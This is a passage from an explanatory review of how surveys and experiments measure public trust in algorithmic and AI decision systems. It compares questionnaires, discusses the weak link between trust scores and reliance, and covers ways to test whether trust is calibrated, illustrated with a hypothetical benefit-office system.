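2. This concern affects how fair, accountable and respectful of privacy the person thinks the system is.
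3. Those three perceptions affect trust in the system and its perceived usefulness.
4. Trust and usefulness affect the intention to use the system.

In a model like this, researchers estimate a coefficient for each link, usually in standard deviations, and multiply the coefficients along a path. To use made-up numbers, suppose people who are one standard deviation more concerned about transparency rate fairness .30 standard deviations lower, and people who rate fairness one standard deviation higher report .40 standard deviations more trust. The path through fairness then contributes −.30 × .40 = −.12 to the estimated effect of transparency concern on trust. Researchers calculate the paths through accountability and privacy the same way and add the results. Aysolmaz and colleagues conclude that transparency concern matters for trust and usefulness through these three perceptions.

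The arrows come from the researchers' theory, though, and the survey can't confirm their direction. Distrust of a system may cause someone to worry about how it decides. ODISSEI's *Understanding concerns of using algorithmic decision making systems* (2019), which describes the project at its start, says the team would study how people's intentions change when they receive an explanation. That would require giving an explanation to some respondents and not to others, but the only experimental difference recorded in the archive is the type of system. The title of the university's summary, which says that an explanation would bring trust, therefore claims more than the survey tested.

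The accountability statements are the most useful part of the questionnaire for studying decisions by public offices. They are about "the organization providing the system", while most of the others are about the system itself. A respondent can therefore express a poor opinion of the software and a good one of the people who would have to correct its mistakes.

### Accuracy and fairness in Flanders

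Martens and colleagues reduced Mayer's three beliefs to two. They replaced ability with perceived accuracy and combined benevolence and integrity into perceived fairness. They also added perceived control, reasoning that being vulnerable to a system means giving up some control over it.

They then asked about the parties behind each system. The fairness items, for example, covered whether the system would handle the respondent's health data fairly, whether its developers would act fairly while building it, and whether the company was fair. For trust, respondents rated how far they trusted the data, the developers and the company, each on a 100-point scale. They did not rate their trust in the system itself, so "trust in ADA Health" is an average of those three ratings.

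Each respondent answered the questions about both systems. The coefficients below show how many standard deviations higher trust was when a belief was one standard deviation stronger and the other two beliefs stayed the same.

| | IBM Watson Oncology | ADA Health |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | .401 | .464 |
| Perceived fairness | .498 | .437 |
| Perceived control | .090 | .201 |
| Variance in trust explained | 69.6% | 64.9% |
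| Correlation between accuracy and fairness | .772 | .689 |

Accuracy and fairness were the strongest predictors for both systems. The data don't show that fairness matters more for the cancer system or that accuracy matters more for the symptom app. When Martens and colleagues forced the coefficient for accuracy to be the same for both systems, the model fitted about as well as before, and the same was true of fairness.

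The order of accuracy and fairness within one system is also uncertain, because the two beliefs correlate so strongly. In a model with only two predictors, the gap between their coefficients equals the gap between their correlations with the outcome, divided by 1 minus the correlation between the predictors. For Watson the divisor is 1 − .772 = .228, so, leaving control aside, a difference of only .022 in how strongly accuracy and fairness correlate with trust would produce the observed gap of .097. A slightly different set of items could reverse the order.

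The difference in control is better supported. It was statistically significant, and it is plausible because a patient uses ADA herself but has access to Watson only through a specialist. An applicant for housing benefit is in much the same position as Watson's patients, so her sense of control might contribute little to her trust. This is only a guess, because cancer treatment and housing benefit differ in many ways.

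The fairness items in this survey mostly concern how data is handled and how software is built. A respondent could give Watson the highest rating on all three and still object to a hospital rule about who gets an expensive treatment, because no item covers such rules. The result shows that beliefs about the conduct of developers and companies predict trust about as well as beliefs about accuracy do. It is weaker evidence of whether people accept the principles behind a decision.

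### Algorithms in general and the human alternative

In *Development and validation of the Attitudes Toward Algorithms Scale*, Bock and Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2025) built a questionnaire (ATAS) that directly measures general attitudes toward algorithmic decision-making, and tested it in three studies. They found that laypeople's attitudes rest on beliefs about how objective and ethical such systems are and how well they perform.

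Performance is the belief closest to reliability and competence, and ethicality is closest to integrity. Objectivity is harder to classify, since the Dutch questionnaire probably treats it as half of fairness, while ATAS separates it from ethicality. The separation seems reasonable, because a respondent may consider the benefit software's appointment rule objective but unethical.

Bock and Rosenthal-von der Pütten also describe laypeople's attitudes as ambivalent, meaning they hold favourable and unfavourable beliefs at the same time. A single overall score would not show this.

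People's opinions of algorithms also depend on the alternative. *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Orbán and Stefkovics, 2025) reports a survey of 2,100 people in Hungary about hypothetical medical diagnoses, hiring decisions, transport and financial investments. In a split-ballot design, a random half of the sample read about decisions involving a human, and the rest read about decisions supported by an automated system. Respondents considered the decisions involving a human more trustworthy in every domain except financial investment.

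Respondents were randomly assigned a version, so the difference must come from the versions and not from the kind of people who answered. The Hungarian study therefore supports a causal claim better than the Dutch or Flemish models do. But involving a human changes several things at once. A respondent might expect fewer mistakes, more sympathy or somebody to complain to, and a single rating of trustworthiness can't separate these reasons.

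Respondents to Rebitschek and colleagues' German survey expected roughly as many errors from human experts as from algorithms. If Hungarians think the same, their preference for human involvement probably has more to do with how they expect to be treated than with accuracy. The exception for investments would fit, because an investor mostly wants a good return and may care little about being heard. This is speculative, since the two surveys used different tasks in different countries. Orbán and Stefkovics also found that a good understanding of AI, few worries about privacy and an open personality could all reduce the negative effect of automation on trust.

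### More capable than well-meaning

*More Capable, Less Benevolent* asks separately what AI can do and whether it means well. It covers five tasks in each of three fields (education, healthcare and creative work), including grading students' work, helping to diagnose diseases and composing music. Answers run from "not at all capable" to "entirely capable" for capability, and from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" for benevolence.

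The title gives the main finding, but the comparison is less direct than it sounds because capability and benevolence were rated with different answer options. The middle option for capability, "somewhat capable", is mildly positive, while the middle option for benevolence, "neither disagree nor agree", is neutral. A respondent with a faintly positive opinion on both might choose the middle option for capability and the one above it for benevolence, and would then seem to find AI more benevolent than capable. Others might make the opposite choice for equally trivial reasons. A proper comparison of the two averages would need the same answer options for both.

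The study also analyzed each belief in each field separately. In all six analyses, the five tasks formed a single component, which is similar to a factor and accounted for 68% to 81% of the variance. So people who think AI is good at grading also tend to think it is good at drafting lesson plans. These analyses don't show whether respondents distinguish capability from benevolence, because none included both.

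*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey to separate technical from ethical qualities. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, and measured perceived trustworthiness with nine items adapted from McKnight's 2002 scale for online vendors. Some items concern technical ability, such as whether most AI applications "produce output that is accurate". Others concern safe and ethical use, such as whether the applications are safe and secure. Respondents answered all nine on the same agreement scale, which avoids the problem of unequal answer options.

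On average, 65% agreed that AI has the technical ability, and 52% agreed that it is safe and ethically sound. In every country, more people agreed about its ability than about its safety and ethics. In Egypt, 83% thought AI systems were accurate and helpful, and 72% thought they were safe and secure. In Finland, the shares were about half and about a third.

The 52% reflects more than integrity. The items on safe and ethical use cover fairness, privacy rights, harm and security, and a system can be insecure even if everyone behind it is honest. Gillespie and colleagues also asked how concerned people were about thirteen possible negative outcomes, and concern was lowest for bias or unfair treatment.

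| Possible outcome | People at least moderately concerned |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risks | 85% |
| Loss of privacy or intellectual property | 82% |
| System failure | 79% |
| Inaccurate outcomes | 77% |
| Bias or unfair treatment | 68% |

These answers suggest that fear of hacking and lost privacy may lower the score for safe and ethical use more than doubts about fairness do. They also show that more people worry about failures and inaccurate results than about unfair treatment, which complicates the view that the public believes in AI's ability and doubts its ethics. Someone may think that AI usually works and still worry about its failures. Gillespie and colleagues also suggest that people may not know how readily AI systems can reproduce bias in their data.

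The survey addresses automated decisions only indirectly. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to answer questions about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources, or AI in general. The AI in human resources comes closest to an automated decision system, but the survey described it as a system that managers use to inform decisions about hiring and promotion, which leaves the decision with a person. The survey also described it from the employer's point of view, as a way to find suitable applicants and predict who will resign.

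### Which figures can be compared

Even the surveys that separate technical from moral qualities ask about different parties and use different words.

| Study | Party rated | Closest to reliability | Closest to integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aysolmaz and colleagues | One type of system, and the organisation providing it | High-quality decisions | Fair treatment, objectivity |
| Martens and colleagues | Developers and companies, and how they use data | Accuracy | Fairness |
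| Bock and Rosenthal-von der Pütten | Algorithmic decision-making in general | Performance | Ethicality |
| *More Capable, Less Benevolent* | AI doing particular tasks | Capability | Benevolence |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Most AI applications, or those of one kind | Accurate and reliable output | Safe and ethical use |

The third column does not include consistency, which is the core of perceived reliability as McKnight defined it. The fourth column ranges from the conduct of a company to the security of a program. The five results can't be compared as measurements of integrity because they are opinions about five different things.

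The surveys also report different kinds of numbers. Average trust in Watson was 62 on the Flemish survey's 100-point scale, which does not mean that 62% of people trusted it, since every respondent could have answered close to 62. This average cannot be meaningfully compared with Gillespie's finding that 46% of people are willing to trust AI.

A percentage also depends on how the researchers group the answers. Gillespie and colleagues report that 54% of people are wary of trusting AI, which combines the 35% who are unwilling to trust it with the 19% who are neither willing nor unwilling. The same answers show that more people are willing to trust AI (46%) than unwilling (35%).

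Two questions in one survey can be hard to compare as well. In the same data, 58% of people consider AI trustworthy, 12 points more than are willing to trust it. Gillespie and colleagues explain that trusting something involves taking a risk, whereas calling it trustworthy does not. This is plausible and fits Mayer's distinction between trustworthiness and trust. But part of the gap may come from the questions, because people rated trustworthiness by how far they agreed with statements about AI, and trust by how willing they were to do things such as share personal information. The gap between 65% for ability and 52% for ethics is safer to interpret because the answer format was the same, although some statements are easier to agree with than others.

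Measuring change over time requires comparing the same countries and the same subject. Gillespie's team surveyed 17 countries in 2022 and found that 63% of people considered AI trustworthy. The comparable figure for 2024 is 56%, rather than the full survey's 58%, because that survey added thirty countries and questions about generative AI. This fall of seven percentage points corresponds to a drop in the mean from 4.8 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale. The same drop in the mean can accompany very different changes in the share who agree. If 20 people in a hundred each move down one point, the mean falls by 0.2, but the share who agree falls by 20 percentage points if they moved from 5 ("somewhat agree") to 4 and stays the same if they moved from 7 to 6.

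Country rankings are riskier because the samples differ between countries. In Nigeria 79% of respondents were willing to trust AI, compared with 25% in Finland. But 78% of the Nigerian respondents had a university degree, compared with 35% of the Finns, and the Nigerian sample was also more urban than the country as a whole. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that their samples in emerging economies contain too many graduates. The differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education, so education is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But statistical controls can't make up for the missing opinions of Nigerians who never answer online surveys, so the 79% is best read as a figure for educated Nigerians who are online.

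Two groups may use the same answer scale differently, so researchers test for measurement invariance. Metric invariance means that each item reflects the underlying belief equally strongly in both groups. Scalar invariance means, in addition, that people with the same belief give the same answer to each item, whichever group they belong to. Researchers need metric invariance to compare relationships between variables across groups, and both kinds to compare group averages.

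Martens and colleagues ran these tests on their two health systems. Metric invariance held, but scalar invariance clearly failed. They still report that people trusted ADA less than Watson (54.7 against 62.1) and rated it lower on accuracy, fairness and control. Some of these differences may come from how particular items work for each system. For example, many people may call IBM a fair company because they know the name, even if they don't consider Watson fairer in general. All respondents also rated Watson first, so some may have rated ADA by comparison with it. If averages from the same people answering in the same language are doubtful, averages from Nigeria and Finland need at least as much caution. Even with careful translation, which Gillespie and colleagues arranged, people in the two countries may not mean the same thing by "somewhat willing".

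The safest comparisons are between random groups who answered the same items in the same survey. Gillespie's figures for different uses of AI allow such a comparison, with 52% of people willing to trust AI in healthcare and 42% willing to trust it in human resources. Each group had about 12,000 people, so the ten-point gap is too large to be due to chance. Some of it may come from the descriptions people read, because the healthcare system was presented as improving the diagnosis of diseases such as cancer and the human resources system as predicting which employees will leave. To find out how much, a survey would have to describe the same system in several ways, for instance as a help to the employer and as a judgement on the applicant.

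## What a trust score says about behaviour and about the system

A trust questionnaire doesn't measure how people behave or how good a system is. If the city surveys its benefit applicants and reports a mean trust score of 5.6 out of 7, councillors can't conclude from that score alone that applicants will go along with the software's decisions, or that the software is good. But researchers have compared trust scores with both behaviour and system quality.

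### Why trust and reliance come apart

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of studies on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust much, as when a benefit applicant has no other route. The clerk who handles appeals may also accept most of the software's decisions regardless of what he thinks of them, even though he seems to have more choice, if his manager has told him to follow it or he has eighty files to clear by Friday. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) list time pressure and social conformity among the circumstances that can make behaviour look like trust when it isn't.

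Whether people rely on a system also depends on the stakes. Schlicker and colleagues note that someone who trusts a system highly may still do a task herself if a mistake would be serious. The reverse is also plausible. A clerk may let software he doubts sort the post, because a letter in the wrong tray takes only a minute to fix.

Convenience can also outweigh doubt. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes interviews with students who relied heavily on AI even though they doubted its competence, citing its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. It suggests that their trust depended on how much they thought a source knew, while their reliance depended more on how easy the source was to approach, and they found human experts harder to approach. Interviews can't establish that this was the cause, but it fits the common experience of asking a chatbot a question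 one would be embarrassed to ask a professor.

People also compare the system with themselves. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) describes a warehouse management experiment in which participants used an automated aid more when their trust in it was high and their confidence in their own ability was low. On a seven-point scale, a new clerk might give the benefit software 4 for trust and himself 2 for confidence, while an experienced colleague gives it 5 and herself 6. The new clerk would probably rely on the software more, although his trust score is lower.

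### How closely trust scores predict reliance

Patton's dissertation also reviews 14 articles in which researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance by observation, such as how often people switched on an aid or followed its advice. The mean correlation between the two was about .15, so differences in trust accounted for roughly 2% of the differences in reliance. If both are normally distributed, about 55 of every 100 people with above-average trust also rely on the system more than average, compared with 50 if trust and reliance were unrelated.

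The individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, and eight of the 25 were negative. The lowest came from a sample of only 18 people and the highest from a sample of only six. The largest samples, of 360 people, gave .30 for a less automated aid and .09 for a more automated one. In the published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) call the average correlation "quite low".

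Trust may be more closely related to how carefully people watch a system. In Patton's review, people with more trust in automation tended to look at it less often or for less time, with a mean correlation of −.31. However, after she excluded a study that did not track eye movements, this figure came from only two studies with 41 people in total.

The same person can follow some of a system's advice and ignore the rest. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 72 students steer a ship to avoid collisions, with an aid that recommended turning left or right. The students had learned a rule of the road that favours turning right. When the aid was correct, they followed 82% of its recommendations to turn right but only 61% of those to turn left. A single trust score for the aid can't explain that gap, because the aid was the same in both cases.

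Trust correlated at .45 with following the advice in this experiment, which leaves about 80% of the differences in behaviour unexplained. By the same calculation, about 65 of every 100 people with above-average trust would follow the advice more than average. The result is consistent with Patton's lower average, because her table already includes a correlation of .45, one of the highest, from an earlier report by Pharmer's team with the same number of participants.

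A correlation that combines several groups can mislead readers about the users within each group. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports an overall correlation of .425 between trust and agreement with the AI's advice. But it reports negative correlations within the groups, which had seen different kinds of explanation or none (−.35, −.17 and −.35, the second not statistically significant). If all these figures are right, the positive correlation must come from differences between groups. One version of the system might have led its users to trust and follow it more, even though more trusting users within each group tended to follow it slightly less. A researcher who saw only the overall figure would wrongly predict that a more trusting user of a given version will follow more of its advice.

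In many experiments everyone uses the same system, so trust scores differ mainly because the people differ, and a low correlation between trust and reliance is no surprise. Scores might still predict that people will rely more on a good system than on a bad one. Patton and Wickens looked separately at experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Trust and reliance both rose as reliability did, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. Improving the benefit software could therefore raise the clerks' trust scores considerably while changing how they handle files much less.

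Even this pattern has exceptions. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave people an aid for identifying colours. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants' reliance followed these changes, but trust ratings did not differ between the groups. Someone who had only the questionnaires would have missed large changes in the aid's accuracy and in how much people relied on it.

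The city's score of 5.6 is therefore poor evidence of what a particular applicant or clerk will do. If the office wants to know how often clerks overrule the software, it would do better to count those cases.

### From the system to the score

The councillors' second conclusion, that a high score means good software, holds only if people's beliefs about the software are accurate. Schlicker and colleagues' trustworthiness assessment model describes how people form such beliefs, adapting theories of how people judge one another's personalities.

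The model starts with the system's characteristics, which are all the facts one could in principle know about it. These facts are the same for everyone. For example, the benefit software wrongly refuses one self-employed applicant in twenty and suspends payments to anyone who misses an appointment.

People also have standards, which Schlicker and colleagues compare to a list of requirements. One applicant may require that the software make no more than two mistakes in a hundred cases and make exceptions for illness. Her neighbour may require only that it catch cheats. In this model, a system's actual trustworthiness is how well its characteristics meet a particular person's standards, so the same software can be trustworthy for the neighbour but not for the applicant. Mayer's definition of integrity similarly depends on who is judging.

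Two people with identical standards may also be right to trust a system to different degrees. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of an AI system that recognises skin cancer in 95% of cases on light skin but only 80% on dark skin. If a light-skinned patient and a dark-skinned patient both require at least 90%, the system meets the requirement only for the light-skinned patient. An average trust score can hide such a difference. If nine in ten benefit applicants are salaried and rate their trust in the software at 6, and the rest are self-employed and rate it at 3, the mean is 5.7.

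People form their opinion of a system from cues, such as a refusal letter, an error message or a published accuracy figure. Their opinion is accurate only if relevant cues exist and they can access them, notice them and interpret them correctly. Each of these four conditions can fail for the benefit software, and it can fail differently for reliability and integrity.

| Condition | How it can fail for reliability | How it can fail for integrity |
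|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the cue is related to the quality | A well-designed letter suggests careful software, but any software can print one | A friendly letter suggests good principles, but an unjust rule can produce one too |
| Availability: the person can get the cue | The office does not publish its error rate for self-employed applicants | The office does not publish the appointment rule |
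| Detection: the person notices the cue | The error rate is on page 40 of an annual report | The rule is in small print on the back of the letter |
| Utilisation: the person interprets the cue correctly | She reads "30% of appeals succeed" as meaning that 30% of all decisions are wrong | She reads "we treat everyone alike" as meaning that the office makes allowances for illness |

The appeals figure is hard to interpret. Suppose the office makes 10,000 decisions, 500 people appeal and 150 of them win. Then 30% of appeals succeed, but the known mistakes are only 1.5% of all decisions. The true error rate may be higher, because some people with good grounds never appeal.

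The weakest condition limits the accuracy of the whole judgement. In the simplest case, a person has only one cue, and it is the only link between the software's quality and her opinion. The correlation between quality and opinion, across many systems, is then the product of two correlations:

accuracy of the judgement = (correlation of quality with cue) × (correlation of cue with opinion)

As a hypothetical example, if the design of the letter correlates with quality at .10 and with people's opinions at .90, opinions will correlate with quality at only .09. The result is the same for an error rate that correlates with quality at .90 but with opinions at only .10 because hardly anyone finds it. In either case, trust scores could be very consistent from one survey to the next and still be almost useless for telling which software is good.

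Many cues come from other people, who have already judged the system by their own standards. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues. An applicant may think better of the software's integrity after seeing a certificate on the office's website, although the certifier checked only its accuracy and data security. The manager who bought the software may sincerely praise it because it saves money. Secondary cues save time, and an expert's judgement is often better than one's own, but people who use these cues also rely on standards they may not share.

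A person judging whether a system is trustworthy may think it meets some requirements, think it fails others, and be unsure about the rest. A mean score doesn't show how many she is unsure about.

The model is a theory about what can go wrong, and it can't be used to estimate how often opinions of real systems are wrong. To find that out, researchers need to know a system's quality independently of what people think of it.

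### Measuring calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual trustworthiness. Researchers can test this by giving different people systems of different quality and checking whether their trust differs accordingly, as Scharowski's team did with accurate and inaccurate chatbots. Testing only one system is not enough, because a mean trust score of 5 for software that is right 90% of the time could come from people who judged it well or from people who would give any software a 5.

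Agreement ratings can't show whether people trust a system the right amount, even when a survey covers several systems. If trust rises from 4 to 5 on a 7-point scale when accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, people have noticed the improvement, but there is no way to tell from the ratings whether 5 is the right amount of trust in a system that is 90% accurate. Rebitschek's team avoided this problem for accuracy by asking people how many errors they expected in 100 cases. Those estimates can be compared directly with the actual number of errors, but integrity has no comparable unit.

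Other researchers judge people's behaviour case by case. Reliance is appropriate if a person follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A clerk who accepts all 100 decisions of software that is 95% accurate gets 95 right, but he has not told good decisions from bad ones. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. In 20 of them, participants could decide before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. Without the first decision, a researcher can't tell whether a clerk who agrees with the software followed it or would have decided the same way anyway.

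How well people adjust their trust depends heavily on whether they learn the outcome. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people answered hard questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In one comparison, the advisor was an AI assistant that either always argued for the correct answer or always argued for the wrong one.

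| | Assistant always right | Assistant always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each conversation | persuaded people 67% of the time | 21% |
| People did not learn the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

When people got feedback, they soon stopped following the bad assistant. Jones and colleagues conclude that without feedback, the two assistants were equally persuasive. They also found that reliance started high and fell when people saw evidence of mistakes, so the good assistant mostly kept the trust it had at the start.

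Most benefit applicants are like the people without feedback, because nobody tells them whether the software's decision was correct unless someone appeals. A high score from them could simply reflect the trust they started with.

### An experiment with honest, transparent and fair explanations

*Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2024) combined opinion, behaviour and real performance in one measure. Its 160 participants estimated the calories in 15 dishes from photographs. For each dish, they chose one of four answers, then saw an AI assistant's answer and explanation. They ticked a box if they thought the assistant could estimate the calories better than they could, and decided whether to submit their own answer or the assistant's. A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten. They then saw the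 correct answer and could adjust a "trust meter" from 0 to 100.

Trust counted as appropriate in a round if three things agreed. For trust in the assistant, these were:

1. The participant thought the assistant was better at the task than she was.
2. The assistant's answer was at least as close to the truth as hers.
3. She chose the assistant's answer.

Trust was also appropriate if a participant thought she was better than the assistant, her answer was at least as close to the correct one, and she chose it. Over-trust meant thinking the assistant was better and choosing its answer when her own was closer, and under-trust was the opposite mistake. If she chose against her own opinion, Mehrotra and colleagues called the round inconsistent, with a good or bad outcome depending on how the choice turned out.

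Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. The baseline gave the source of the data and the calorie estimate. The honest version said that honesty is important, then described how uncertain the assistant was. The transparent version described how the assistant had reached its answer. The fair version pointed out possible bias, for example that the people who had labelled a picture of an Indian curry were all from Western countries and none was a chef.

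| Share of rounds | Baseline | Honesty | Transparency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | 41.8% | 43.3% | 41.0% | 55.2% |
| Inconsistent, good outcome | 32.7% | 28.5% | 30.2% | 21.8% |
| Inconsistent, bad outcome | 7.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Under-trust | 12.3% | 15.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Over-trust | 5.0% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 8.8% |

Only the fair explanations significantly increased appropriate trust, meaning the match between trust and performance. However, the honest explanations raised scores on the trust meter by about 8 points over the baseline, while the fair ones raised them by about 4, an increase that could be due to chance. A company that chose between explanations by their trust scores would therefore have picked the honest version, even though that version hardly improved appropriate trust.

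However, the fair explanations improved people's choices only slightly. People chose an answer at least as good as the alternative in 77.0% of rounds with the fair explanations and 74.5% with the baseline (the sums of the first two rows of the table). Most of the gain in appropriate trust came from people's choices matching their stated opinions more often, and only a little came from better choices.

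Participants' choices did not match their stated opinions in 28% to 41% of rounds, depending on the explanation, which is another sign of the gap between trust and reliance. Some of these choices were sensible. One participant thought the assistant was better at identifying a dish but chose his own answer because the assistant had been wrong about a similar dish. Another was testing what would happen if he said he trusted the assistant and then ignored it.

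The measure is also strict, because it judges trust separately for each dish. The assistant was right about 11 of the 15 dishes. Someone who knew this, and so always trusted and chose it, would still count as over-trusting whenever it was wrong and her own answer was closer. Her trust in those rounds would be "inappropriate", even though it could be well calibrated to the assistant's average performance.

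Mehrotra and colleagues defined trustworthiness as performance on the task, which is the study's main limitation for anyone interested in integrity. The explanations expressed different principles, but the assistant's actual integrity did not vary. One participant in the honesty group said he trusted the assistant because it mostly talked about being honest. In Schlicker's terms, this cue was of doubtful relevance, since a dishonest program could print the same sentence.

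The city could test whether integrity ratings are calibrated by running two equally accurate versions of its software, one that excuses people in hospital from appointments and one that does not. It would first ask applicants which rule they find acceptable, then have them rate the software after receiving their usual letters. The ratings would probably be almost the same for both versions, because few applicants encounter the rule. If 3% of those under the strict version have had their benefit suspended and rate its integrity 2 instead of 6, the mean falls by only 0.12. The city could then show everyone the rule that applied to them and ask again. If ratings from people who reject the strict rule now differed clearly between the two versions, the first round had measured their opinion of software whose principles they did not know.
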